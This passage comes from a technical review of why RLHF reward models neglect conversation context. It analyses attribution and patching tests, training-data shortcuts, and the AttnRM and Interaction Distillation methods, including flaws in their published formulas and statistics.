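where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the context without the segment. If the satay trails the sesame noodles by 1.0 with the allergy turn in place and leads by 0.8 without it, the turn moves the gap by 1.8 points toward the safe recipe. For ten segments this takes 22 passes through the model, and it captures every route from the segment to the reward, including those through the separator and the response tokens. Its main weakness is that a conversation with a turn missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

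Gradient attribution takes less compute, because one forward and one backward pass give a value for every token. It computes how fast the output would change with each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input, and multiplies this slope by the embedding. But the slope describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing the mention of an allergy.

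Recent work has applied both methods to models that score responses, though mostly to find which parts of the response earned the reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a response token's contribution as the drop in reward when a padding token replaces it. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses gradients to divide a judge's verdict among the response tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead masks chosen tokens in the prompt, keeps the response fixed, and divides the resulting change in score among the masked tokens. Its score is the probability that a language model assigns to the response. Replacing this probability with a reward gap would turn the method into a check on context use.

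Activation patching can also locate where the information travels. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on both, then rerun it on the second prompt with one internal state copied from the first run. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. For a reward model, the two inputs could be the conversation with the allergy and the one in which the user loves peanuts, each followed by the same recipe.

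Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied patching to reward models, but his patches swap states between the preferred and the rejected response and leave the context unchanged. He compared the patching effects with a simpler measure, the amount that each layer's attention and feed-forward parts add to the reward. The reward splits exactly into these amounts because it is a weighted sum of the last token's final state. The parts that added the most did not tend to have the largest patching effects, which suggests that these amounts don't show what the reward depends on. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for a Skywork reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, another Llama-based model.

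These averages come from three preference pairs per model, and the patching results should also be read with caution. On the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, patching the first layer's feed-forward part changed the reward by 30.3 points, while the average gap between the responses in such pairs is 6.4. Replacing the whole response would change the reward only by that pair's gap. Unless this pair is very unusual, the patch probably put the model into a state that no real input produces. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can do this, and his library includes a check for it.

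*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) identifies a further problem. The measured effect of patching one component also depends on the states of the others. If two heads both carried information about the allergy to the last token and either alone was enough, patching them one at a time would show no effect. Only patching both together would reveal that the model had used the allergy.

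## Why training lets a reward model neglect the context

Researchers have blamed the training loss, the preference data and the transformer architecture for this failure. The data look like the main cause. The Bradley–Terry loss lets a reward model ignore the context only to the extent that the model can fit the preference data without it, and the argument for blaming the architecture is weak. However, nobody seems to have run the experiment that would separate the effects of the three.

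### The loss

It helps to split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)$$

Here $c$ depends only on the context, $g$ only on the response, and $h$ on how well the two fit together. Mao and colleagues call $g$ the prompt-free reward, because it stays the same whatever context the response is paired with. Both responses in a preference pair share one context, so $c(x)$ cancels in the reward gap:

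$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \big[g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big] + \big[h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\big]$$

The context can therefore affect the loss only through $h$.

Losing $c(x)$ matters when developers compare rewards across contexts, but it doesn't seem to harm rankings within one. *Poolwise* reports a test of this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and human ratings of four responses per context. One version of the model learned only from the differences between ratings within a context, while another also learned each context's average rating. When each version picked the best 30% of responses from many contexts, the second version's picks were rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. But the first version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same context, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3%. So the cancellation doesn't explain why a reward model would favor a response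 that recommends satay to someone with a peanut allergy.

The more serious problem is that $g$ alone can fit the training labels. Mao and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible responses than training examples, so different examples typically contain different response pairs. If a pair appears under only one context, a reward that ignores the context can still fit its label.

Suppose the sesame noodles beat the satay in the allergy conversation and the two recipes appear nowhere else in the data. If $g$ alone puts the sesame noodles 4 points ahead, the loss on this pair is 0.018. If the data also includes the conversation in which the user loves peanuts and the satay wins, the same gap of 4 gives a loss of 4.018 on that pair.

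| Gap, sesame minus satay | Loss, user is allergic | Loss, user loves peanuts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in both contexts | 0.018 | 4.018 | 2.018 |
| 0 in both contexts | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 if allergic, −4 if not | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

On reversed pairs like these, a response-only reward does best by scoring both responses equally, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each pair, the same as guessing. Only a reward that uses the context can do better, so only reversed pairs force a model to use it. Even these pairs may not be enough in practice. Mao and colleagues added many of them to a dataset and found that ordinary training still produced a reward that depended mostly on the response.

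This argument shows that a response-only reward can fit the training data, but not that training will produce one. To fit every pair in HH-RLHF through $g$ alone, a model would have to memorise about 161,000 separate preferences. Dou and colleagues trained their model for a single epoch, so it processed each pair only once. It could achieve a low loss on a new pair only by applying something it had learned from earlier pairs. If checking for allergies predicted the labels better than anything in the responses did, the same loss would favour that check.

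The loss leads a reward model to neglect the context only if a rule based on the response alone predicts the labels of pairs the model hasn't seen. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are longer than the losing ones. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

Even then, a model that can learn from the context why the shorter response sometimes wins can still lower its loss substantially. If it relies on length alone, its best gap in favour of the longer response is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which gives an average loss of 0.50. At that gap, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is four times as large in magnitude for each pair in which the shorter response won (0.80) as for each of the others (0.20).

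Liu and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference data can't always show whether labellers chose a response because it fit the context or because of some feature of the response itself. Their proof uses an extreme case in which the two are perfectly correlated. For example, if the response that fit the context was always the longer one, no amount of such data could show which of the two labellers preferred. Real datasets contain exceptions, but a model can learn from them only if there are enough of them and their labels are sufficiently reliable.

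Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary data also lacks off-topic responses. A reward model never has to choose between a noodle recipe and a good explanation of photosynthesis for the same prompt, so it can do well in training without learning to check whether a response answers the question at all.

### Relevant segments near the end

Dou and colleagues suggest that models neglect the context because of where its relevant parts are. They took HH-RLHF conversations with more than 300 tokens of context and cut each context into ten equal segments. For each segment, they gave GPT-4o the segment, the full context and both responses, and asked whether the segment was relevant to judging the responses. GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no. They checked its answers against a small set of labelled examples.

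Relevant segments appeared throughout the context in both the training and the validation data, but were concentrated toward the end. Dou and colleagues say this pattern is normal in real conversations but call it a "catastrophic bias" for preference modelling. They consider it too expensive, and often impractical, to build a dataset with evenly spread relevant segments.

The pattern plausibly explains why a reward model neglects early turns. If the current request usually contains what the model needs, training does little to teach it to look for an allergy mentioned three turns earlier. But the pattern does not explain well why a model would neglect the context as a whole, because a model trained on such data should learn to use the end of the context. Dou and colleagues' masking test showed that their own model did.

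GPT-4o's instructions introduced one response as good and the other as bad, so its labels may have been biased toward segments that justified that outcome. It also labeled each segment separately. If the user mentioned her allergy twice, GPT-4o could mark both turns as relevant, although a reward model would need only one. Nobody trained a second model on data with a different distribution, so the link between position and neglect is still a correlation within one dataset.

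### Noisy labels

Unreliable labels further weaken the incentive to use the context. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF. A model can match the labels more often than annotators match each other, because it learns from many labels and some of their errors average out. Dou and colleagues reached 72.0%, so the paper is wrong to treat 63% as roughly the highest accuracy a model could reach.

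We can estimate a better ceiling by assuming that each annotator independently picks the correct response with the same probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $q$ is about 0.755. A perfect reward model would therefore match only about 75.5% of the labels, and a model at 72.0% would have little left to gain from using the context better. This estimate is rough because real annotators don't make errors independently or equally often on every pair.

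Under the same assumption, label errors limit how much a model can lower its loss by learning to use the context. On a pair where the context decides the preference, a model trained on perfect labels can reduce its loss from 0.693 to nearly zero. If 24.5% of the labels are wrong, the lowest average loss it can reach is 0.557, a reduction of 0.136, or about a fifth of the reduction possible with perfect labels. If one pair in ten depended on an early turn, using those turns would lower the average loss over the whole dataset by about 0.014. That is a small signal for learning which remarks matter for which answers, because those relationships vary so much.

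### Shortcuts in the responses

Length is the best-known shortcut that lets a reward model score a response without using the context. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined reward models for three sets of preference data: answers to open-ended questions, answers on StackExchange, and synthetic conversations. Rewards correlated strongly with length. When policies were trained with these reward models, rewards for responses of similar length rose little on the open-ended questions and synthetic conversations, so most of the increase in reward there came from longer responses.

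But length predicts labels much better in some datasets than in others. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) tested a rule that chose between responses by length alone. On MT-Bench, a small dataset, the rule was right almost 70% of the time. On HH-RLHF it made a choice in 89% of cases and was right in only 52.4% of those. So length explains very little of the 72.0% accuracy of Dou and colleagues' model, and almost none of the 61.84% it still reached with 97% of the context removed. If that model relies on a response-only shortcut, the shortcut must be subtler than length, perhaps tone or signs of a refusal.

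*UNMASK* (2026) searched for such patterns in the subsets of a preference benchmark. In mathematics, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds that a response was the preferred one by 22.7. Mismatched parentheses also multiplied the odds, by 3.34, presumably an accident of how the benchmark was built. For factual questions, section headings multiplied the odds by 2.83. But in the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant.

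That last result makes sense if the quality of a response there depends on what the instruction asked for. For example, a 50-word answer is right if the user asked for 50 words but wrong if she asked for 100. The result suggests that developers can build data without obvious response-only shortcuts, though the search covered only the patterns on its list. Because these patterns are in test data, they show how a model could score well without reading the context, but not that training datasets contain the same cues.

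To test whether a preference dataset teaches a reward model to use the context, one could train one model on the two responses alone and another on the responses and the context, then compare their losses. If adding the context lowered the loss only slightly, training on the dataset would do little to make a reward model use it. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) provide a suitable method in *Data Checklist*, measuring in bits how much a part of the input lowers a trained model's uncertainty about the label. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full tweets provided 0.649 bits and a list of offensive words alone provided 0.563, so most of the information the model could use was in those words. They also found that a difference in length between responses, which a model can detect without the context, is a common artifact in preference datasets.

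The closest available estimate of response-only accuracy on HH-RLHF is probably 61.84%, which is about 12 points above guessing, compared with 22 for the full model. This may be too low, because the model that scored 61.84% was trained with the context and might have learned better response-only rules without it. It may also be too high, because 3% of the context remained.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts that use the context. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) includes sycophancy among the shortcuts it tries to remove, alongside length, varied vocabulary and sentiment. It measures sycophancy by asking a language model how far a response agrees with or flatters the user. A reward model that favors agreement has to use the context, even if badly, because agreement depends on what the user said.

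*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studied personalised reward models, which receive examples of a user's past preferences as part of the context. These examples improved accuracy in training, so the models were using them. But when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the examples, the models seldom changed their choices. The paper suggests that the models may have relied on easier cues, such as which questions the user had asked before. A large difference between the two models in the measurement above would therefore show that the context helps predict labels, but not that a model uses the right part of it.

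### The architecture

Zang blames the architecture. He says that the causal mask makes a reward model concentrate on later tokens, and that a discriminative reward model cannot compare two responses word by word because it reads them separately. He argues that these limitations are more fundamental than noise in the data.

The last token can attend to the whole context, and the mask doesn't bias attention towards later tokens. If anything, it biases attention towards earlier ones, because more tokens can attend to them. In a ten-token sequence where each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can attend to, the first token receives 29% of all the attention and the last receives 1%. The last token gives 10% of its own attention to each token. If a trained reward model concentrates on the end of the sequence, it must have learned to do so, either in pretraining or from the preference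 data.

Zang's comparison of correct and incorrect decisions doesn't support his explanation either. The same mask applied to both, so the mask alone can't explain why the model got some pairs right and others wrong.

The context tokens can't attend to the response, which is a real limitation. Suppose the user mentions that she had a tooth out this morning, and one response suggests noodles with crunchy toppings. The model computes its states for the tooth turn without seeing the response, so those states must already contain the information needed to detect the conflict with "crunchy". A two-way mask would let the model interpret the tooth turn in light of the crunchy toppings. The one-way mask probably makes some comparisons harder, but language models face the same task in ordinary use. A chat model can answer a question about something the user said ten turns earlier, although it processed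 that turn before it saw the question.

Other evaluations show that reward models of the usual kind can use the context:

- *EVALUESTEER* (2025) balanced its preference pairs so that a model without information about the user should do no better than chance. Accuracy improved when the context described the user's values or preferred style. Discriminative models did better with style than with values, while judges showed the reverse.
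- *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) added a motive to the context of a request. When the motive was malicious, most reward models changed their scores significantly, and for requests that were harmless in themselves their preference moved from complying to refusing.

The second study also found large differences between models. For harmful requests, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive, while other models ranked it lower. Most public reward models have the same causal mask, so differences in training are more likely to explain this variation.

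Another problem with Zang's second reason is that a model can tell whether a recipe contains peanuts, and whether the user is allergic to them, without seeing the other recipe. Reading both responses together could make some shortcuts easier, since the model could compare their lengths directly. Mao and colleagues suggest that judges which read everything in one sequence may rely less on prompt-free preferences, but they did not test this. The main model in Liu and colleagues' work reads both responses in one sequence, and changing only its training data still improved it, so joint reading had evidently not removed the problem.

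Zang's own remedy changes only the training and keeps the mask and the separate reading when the model scores responses. If it works as he reports, the architecture was not preventing the model from doing better.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To compare the effects of the training data and the causal attention mask, researchers could train four reward models from the same base model on the same responses. Each pair of responses would appear under two contexts. In the ordinary data, the second context would change an irrelevant detail, such as the user's name, and the label would stay the same. In the reversed data, it would change a relevant detail, such as the user's allergy, and the label would flip. For each dataset, one model would read the context and then the response. The other would read the response, the context, and the response again, so that the context tokens could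 attend to the response and the input would still end with it.

The test would use new conversations with reversed preferences and place the deciding detail several turns before the request. A case would count as correct only if the model chose correctly in both versions, so random choices would score 25%. If the data are the main cause, reversed data should raise the score a lot and the extra copy should add little. If the mask is the main cause, the extra copy should help even with ordinary data. If both matter, the model with reversed data and the extra copy should clearly outperform the other three.

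Two more training runs would test the remaining explanations. The first would use the same ordinary data but train on ratings of single responses, which would show whether neglect depends on the Bradley–Terry loss. It probably doesn't, because the smaller Skywork model in Xu and colleagues' wrong-question test showed signs of a shortcut, and models of that kind typically don't learn from preference pairs. The second would train on reversed pairs in which the deciding detail always appears in the last turn. If that model did well when the allergy was in the current request but failed when it was three turns back, the position of the deciding detail in the training data would itself be a cause of neglect.

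## Training attention toward relevant segments: AttnRM

Dou and colleagues propose AttnRM, which makes the reward model's attention part of its training loss. A language model first marks the segments of each training context that matter for judging the responses. Training then raises the last token's attention to those segments while the reward model learns from the preference labels as usual. The architecture stays the same, and the trained model scores conversations like any other discriminative reward model, without segment labels.

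### Marking the relevant segments

For training pairs whose context is longer than 300 tokens, Dou and colleagues use a language model, which they call the verifier, to mark the relevant tenths of the context. They follow the same procedure they used to find where relevant segments occur in HH-RLHF. They tried two verifiers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They don't explain how they handle shorter contexts, where the attention terms could apply to all the tokens or be left out.

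If the noodle conversation were 300 tokens long, each segment would have 30 tokens. The verifier should mark the segment that mentions the peanut allergy and probably the last one, which contains the request for a quick dinner. The unmarked segments aren't included in the attention terms. Because the cuts don't follow sentence boundaries, a marked segment may be mostly small talk about restaurants, with only a few tokens about the allergy.

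### The two attention terms

Let $s_i^{(l)}$ be the raw attention score between the last token's query and the key of context token $i$ in layer $l$, before softmax. If $c$ is the set of tokens in the marked segments and the model has $L$ layers, the first term is the average score over those tokens and all layers:

$$Z = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} \bar{s}_i, \qquad \bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} s_i^{(l)}$$

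Dou and colleagues call $Z$ the attention strength. When they trained a model to increase it, the model tended to give very large scores to a few tokens, which they suspected were useful only on the training data. They therefore added a second term, the attention disparity, which is the standard deviation of the tokens' scores:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\big(\bar{s}_i - Z\big)^2}$$

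The last token's query depends on the response, so training computes both terms once for the chosen response and once for the rejected one. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\big[Z_c + Z_r\big] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\big[J_c + J_r\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The table shows how the attention terms change the loss for a marked segment of four tokens, assuming that the scores are the same for both responses.

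| Average scores of the four tokens | Z | J | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.73 | −0.15 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 |

The first two rows have the same strength, but the uneven scores in the second row lose most of the benefit. This can be counterproductive, because uneven scores may be the better way to read the segment if only one of its four tokens is "peanuts".

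The attention terms treat both responses alike, so they don't indicate which is better. They train the model to attend to the allergy turn from the last token, but the model still has to learn from the preference labels that an allergy counts against satay. That turn could also receive strong attention and contribute almost nothing, because its contribution depends on the value vectors too.

### Problems in the published formulas

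The paper's text describes the strength term as an average of softmax attention, but its formula uses raw scores. Unlike softmax attention, raw scores have no upper limit, and adding 1 to the score of every token in the sequence would lower the loss by 0.5 without changing any attention weight. A model could therefore keep lowering its total loss indefinitely without using the context any better, even though the Bradley–Terry loss can't fall below zero.

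Softmax weights would close that loophole but make the strength term very weak. The weights sum to one, so 30 tokens can have an average weight of at most 1/30. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the term could lower the loss by at most 0.017, compared with a preference loss of 0.693 for a model that scores both responses equally.

The printed formula for the disparity subtracts $Z$, an average over layers, from each token's sum over layers. The formula for $J$ above uses the average in both places, which is almost certainly what Dou and colleagues intended. Suppose a model has 32 layers and every marked token has a score of 1 in every layer. Attention is even, so the disparity should be 0, but the printed formula gives 32 − 1 = 31. The penalty would then be 6.2, far more than the 0.5 gained from the strength term. As printed, the two terms together would push the average score toward zero instead of raising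 it.

The pseudocode also has the wrong signs. It applies gradient descent to an expression that adds $Z$ and subtracts $J$, which would lower the attention to relevant segments and make it less even. The main text has the correct signs, so this is probably a write-up error. Anyone reimplementing AttnRM from the paper would still have to guess whether the scores were raw or normalised.

### Attention after training

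Dou and colleagues compared the attention maps of a standard reward model and AttnRM on samples from the RMB benchmark. Averaged over all layers, the context's share of the last token's attention rose from 13.5% to 33.4%. The combined share of the start token and the separator fell from 74% to 52%, and the response's share rose from 12% to 15%. Training therefore changed the attention weights, which raising every raw score equally would not have done. A shift this large is hard to explain with a term worth at most 0.017, which suggests that the code used raw scores. The shift doesn't show which version of the disparity formula the code used, since pushing scores toward zero would also raise attention if the scores started out negative.

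The end of the context gained the most attention. The last fifth received 26% of the context's attention in the standard model and 32% in AttnRM. This is the expected effect of the verifier's labels, because relevant segments in HH-RLHF are concentrated toward the end. Dou and colleagues blame that concentration for the original neglect of the context, yet AttnRM trains on labels with the same concentration. All five fifths gained weight, so early turns get more attention than before. But the maps don't mark which segments were relevant, so they can't show whether the extra attention went to those segments.

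### Policies trained with AttnRM

The main experiments use each reward model to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies answered 100 random prompts from each test set. GPT-4o then compared two policies' answers to each prompt, presented in random order, and picked the better answer or declared a tie.

Two of the rival methods address unreliable labels and other weaknesses of preference data. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and LSAM adjusts the loss according to how reliable each label seems. Each cell in the table below gives wins, ties and losses for the version with AttnRM.

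| Comparison | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnRM against the standard model | 36, 44, 20 | 38, 40, 22 | 62, 9, 29 |
| AttnRM against WARM | 29, 53, 18 | 24, 58, 18 | 47, 11, 42 |
| AttnRM against LSAM | 33, 46, 21 | 19, 67, 14 | 50, 8, 42 |
| AttnRM with WARM against WARM | 44, 29, 27 | 26, 57, 17 | 53, 13, 34 |
| AttnRM with LSAM against LSAM | 31, 47, 22 | 33, 45, 22 | 57, 10, 33 |

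The 62 to 29 result against the standard model on summaries is too uneven to attribute to the choice of prompts, because equally good policies would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons. The harmlessness and helpfulness results are borderline, since equally good policies would produce splits like these about one time in twenty.

The evidence that AttnRM beats WARM or LSAM is much weaker. Equally good policies would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 42 nearly half the time. Even over all three test sets, AttnRM's results of 102 wins to 77 losses against LSAM and 100 to 78 against WARM could be due to chance. Adding AttnRM to either method looks more useful. The combined versions won 123 to 78 against WARM and 121 to 77 against LSAM, and splits like those would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times.

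These calculations account only for the choice of prompts. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from the same reward model, and Dou and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also list the standard model separately from a baseline that adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, which suggests that the standard run had no such penalty. Without one, a policy has more opportunity to exploit errors in its reward model. Against the penalised baseline, AttnRM won 31 to 23 on harmlessness, 32 to 23 on helpfulness and 59 to 27 on summaries.

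Dou and colleagues explain the strong summarisation result by saying that summaries require more attention to the context. This is plausible, since a good summary must match the post. But they told GPT-4o to assess the potential harm of the two summaries, without mentioning accuracy or completeness. GPT-4o may have considered accuracy anyway, because they ended the prompt by asking which summary was better. It would be better to have GPT-4o, or preferably people, count errors and omissions.

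They also tested the policies on prompts from three datasets not used to train the reward model: SafeRLHF, Oasst1 and Alpaca Farm. Across these datasets, AttnRM's policy won 102 comparisons against the standard model's policy and lost 58, so its advantage is probably not specific to HH-RLHF prompts.

### Accuracy on other preference data

Accuracy on preference pairs tests the reward model directly, without a policy or GPT-4o as a judge. All the models in this table were trained on HH-RLHF. WebGPT is an OpenAI dataset of questions, each with two answers to compare.

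| Reward model | WebGPT | SHP | RMB, helpful | RMB, harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.21 | 52.05 | 56.24 | 66.68 | 58.80 |
| LSAM | 60.79 | 52.94 | 57.41 | 67.92 | 59.77 |
| WARM | 62.55 | 53.19 | 57.03 | 67.41 | 60.05 |
| AttnRM | 62.59 | 53.97 | 58.08 | 68.31 | 60.74 |
| AttnRM with WARM | 62.82 | 54.17 | 58.20 | 68.42 | 60.90 |

AttnRM beats the standard model on all four test sets, by a modest 1.9 points on average. Its lead over WARM is only 0.7 points. All these models remain close to chance on SHP, where the best gets 54% of pairs right.

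AttnRM's largest gain, 2.4 points, is on WebGPT. The contexts there are questions without earlier turns, so the gain can't come from using earlier turns better. AttnRM may use the question better, or the attention terms may reduce overfitting in general. WARM gains almost as much on WebGPT without any attention term.

Differences between training setups can be much larger than these gains. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) also trained a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HH-RLHF in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, a version of Zang's paper that lists Dou as a co-author. It got 56.63% of RMB's harmlessness pairs right, ten points below the standard model in the table, although the two were within half a point on helpfulness. AttnRM's gain may well be real, since it comes from a comparison within one setup, but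 training each model several times would show how much accuracy varies by chance.

### Whether choosing the segments helps

The verifier is the resource-intensive part of AttnRM, so it is worth using only if it works better than applying the attention terms to the whole context. Dou and colleagues compared five versions with the standard model, using 200 prompts similar to the training data and 200 from SafeRLHF and Oasst1. The table shows wins, losses and the win rate excluding ties.

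| Version | HH-RLHF prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity term only | 47 to 39 (54.65%) | 46 to 39 (54.12%) |
| Strength term only | 55 to 43 (56.12%) | 70 to 43 (61.95%) |
| Both terms, no verifier | 42 to 31 (57.53%) | 54 to 32 (62.79%) |
| Both terms, Llama 3 verifier | 57 to 34 (62.64%) | 49 to 29 (62.82%) |
| Both terms, GPT-4o verifier | 74 to 42 (63.79%) | 71 to 38 (65.14%) |

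On the unfamiliar prompts, the Llama 3 verifier adds 0.03 points to the win rate and the GPT-4o verifier adds 2.35. Excluding ties, only 86 comparisons remain for the version without a verifier and 109 for the version with GPT-4o. The standard errors of these two win rates are about 5.2 and 4.6 points, so the standard error of their difference is about 7 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. The true benefit of the GPT-4o verifier could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +16 points.

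Excluding ties may understate the benefit, because the version with the GPT-4o verifier had fewer of them. Over all 400 prompts, that version won 65 more comparisons than it lost, compared with 43 more for the Llama 3 verifier and 33 more without a verifier. The gap between 65 and 33 is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be chance. So most of the measured advantage on unfamiliar prompts appears without any segment labels, though GPT-4o's labels may add something.

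Even if GPT-4o's labels had a clear advantage, relevance might not be the reason, because restricting the terms to a few segments also changes how many tokens they apply to, and relevant segments are mostly near the end. Two easy controls would be to mark the same number of segments at random and to always mark the last few. If marking the last few worked as well as using GPT-4o's labels, developers could drop the verifier, but the method would be doing little to direct attention to details such as an allergy mentioned early in a conversation.

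### Sensitivity to the coefficients

Dou and colleagues varied the strength coefficient from 0.01 to 2 and the disparity coefficient from 0.01 to 1, changing one at a time. Every version won more comparisons against the standard model than it lost, with win rates between 55.1% and 65.1%. They write that a very high strength coefficient makes the model pay too little attention to response quality and do worse than the standard model. Their plotted results don't show this, but the concern is reasonable because a model that attended only to the context couldn't distinguish the two responses.

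The published coefficients have the highest win rate on both groups of prompts, and their win counts match the main results exactly. Dou and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen the coefficients using the same verdicts they report as results. With standard errors of about 5 points, the best of nine settings will usually look better than it is. The average over all nine is 59.3% on HH-RLHF prompts and 61.5% on the others, which is probably a fairer estimate of what AttnRM achieves. But all nine settings were apparently compared with the same policy from the standard model, so if that policy came from an unlucky training run, every setting would look too good.

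### Tests of context use

The direct evidence that AttnRM uses the context more comes from the two conversations that Dou and colleagues edited by hand, since better policies and higher accuracy don't establish this. After the edit to the diet conversation, AttnRM gives the unsuitable response a reward of 1.57, while the standard model gives it 2.91. In the laptop conversation, the edit raised the standard model's reward for gaming laptops by 0.84 but raised AttnRM's by only 0.04, from 1.37 to 1.41.

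The laptop result is encouraging because the deciding remark, that the laptop is for work and browsing, comes early. But a model that ignored the last request would also give a steady reward. The evidence is also weak because it consists of two hand-picked examples, neither of which includes a second response for comparison.

Dou and colleagues report the reversal test only for the standard model, which kept its original preference in 81% of cases. They don't report a masking test for AttnRM either. Running the reversal test on AttnRM was the obvious next step. It would need no further training and would give better evidence about context use than all the GPT-4o comparisons together. If AttnRM still kept its preference in, say, 78% of cases, its gains would have to come mainly from something other than better use of the context. If the figure fell to 50%, with the changes in the right direction,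 the case for supervising attention would be much stronger.

### Cost and later work

Labeling each training pair with a long context takes ten verifier calls, and each call repeats the full context and both responses. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs exceeded 300 tokens, labeling them would take about 400,000 calls, each with written reasoning. Dou and colleagues report that training a reward model takes about six hours on two nodes, but they give no figure for the labeling. Numbering the segments and asking about all ten in one call would cut calls by 90%. It would also let the verifier detect when two segments contain the same information. The attention terms should add little computation, since they need only the last token's scores.

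All the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, a limitation Dou and colleagues acknowledge. A larger model may already use the context better and gain less, or it may make better use of the extra attention.

No independent team seems to have replicated AttnRM. Zang and colleagues include WARM among their baselines but not AttnRM, even though the two papers share an author, a training dataset and a benchmark. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes an experiment that directly rewarded a model that processes images and text for attending to the image while it reasoned. Performance improved little or not at all, and on some tasks it got worse. The experiment used reinforcement learning on a model that generates text, so it doesn't refute AttnRM, but it shows that increasing attention to the right input doesn't necessarily improve the output.

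*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor also co-authored by Dou, no longer uses attention as the target. It adds a term to the loss that increases the conditional mutual information between the context and the reward, meaning how much the context reveals about the reward once the response is known. This target is more direct because a model can attend to the allergy turn without changing its reward for satay, but it can't increase this mutual information without making some rewards depend more on the context.

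## Copying attention patterns from a smaller model: Interaction Distillation

Zang's method, Interaction Distillation, trains the reward model to produce an attention map similar to that of a smaller model, called the teacher. Unlike AttnRM, it doesn't need a language model to mark the relevant segments. Zang blames the failure on the causal mask and on reading the two responses separately, and the teacher has neither limitation.

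The technique comes from text matching, where a model predicts how two texts relate, for example whether one sentence implies the other. Models that process both texts together are accurate but slow. *VIRT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) took models that process the texts separately and trained them to imitate the attention of a model that processes them together.

### The teacher and the four blocks

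The teacher is DeBERTa-large, a transformer without a causal mask, so each token can attend to every other token. Zang fine-tuned it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. For each preference pair, the teacher receives a single input containing the context with the chosen response, followed by the same context with the rejected response. The allergy conversation therefore appears twice, once before the sesame noodles response and once before the satay response.

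The teacher's attention map has four blocks:

| Block | Tokens that attend | Tokens they attend to | In a standard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_{c \to c}$ | Chosen sequence | Chosen sequence | Earlier tokens only |
| $A_{r \to r}$ | Rejected sequence | Rejected sequence | Earlier tokens only |
| $A_{c \to r}$ | Chosen sequence | Rejected sequence | Absent |
| $A_{r \to c}$ | Rejected sequence | Chosen sequence | Absent |

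The reward model still reads each sequence separately, with its usual mask. But it computes a query and a key for every token, so the training code can multiply any query by any key, even for tokens that can't attend to each other. For the third block this gives

$$A^{\text{sim}}_{c \to r} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_c K_r^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q_c$ holds the queries of the chosen sequence, $K_r$ the keys of the rejected one, and $d$ is the vectors' length. The other blocks work the same way. These maps are simulated in the sense that no information moves along them. The reward still comes from the model's ordinary masked attention.

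### The added loss

The distillation loss compares the two models' maps in their last layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{\|A_{c \to c} - A^{\text{sim}}_{c \to c}\|}{l_c} + \frac{\|A_{r \to r} - A^{\text{sim}}_{r \to r}\|}{l_r} + \frac{\|A_{c \to r} - A^{\text{sim}}_{c \to r}\|}{l_c} + \frac{\|A_{r \to c} - A^{\text{sim}}_{r \to c}\|}{l_r}\right]$$

Here $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the two sequences in tokens, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$. Zang tried supervising up to 24 layers, but supervising only the last layer worked best. He attributes this to the two models having different numbers of layers, so that layers at the same position don't do equivalent work.

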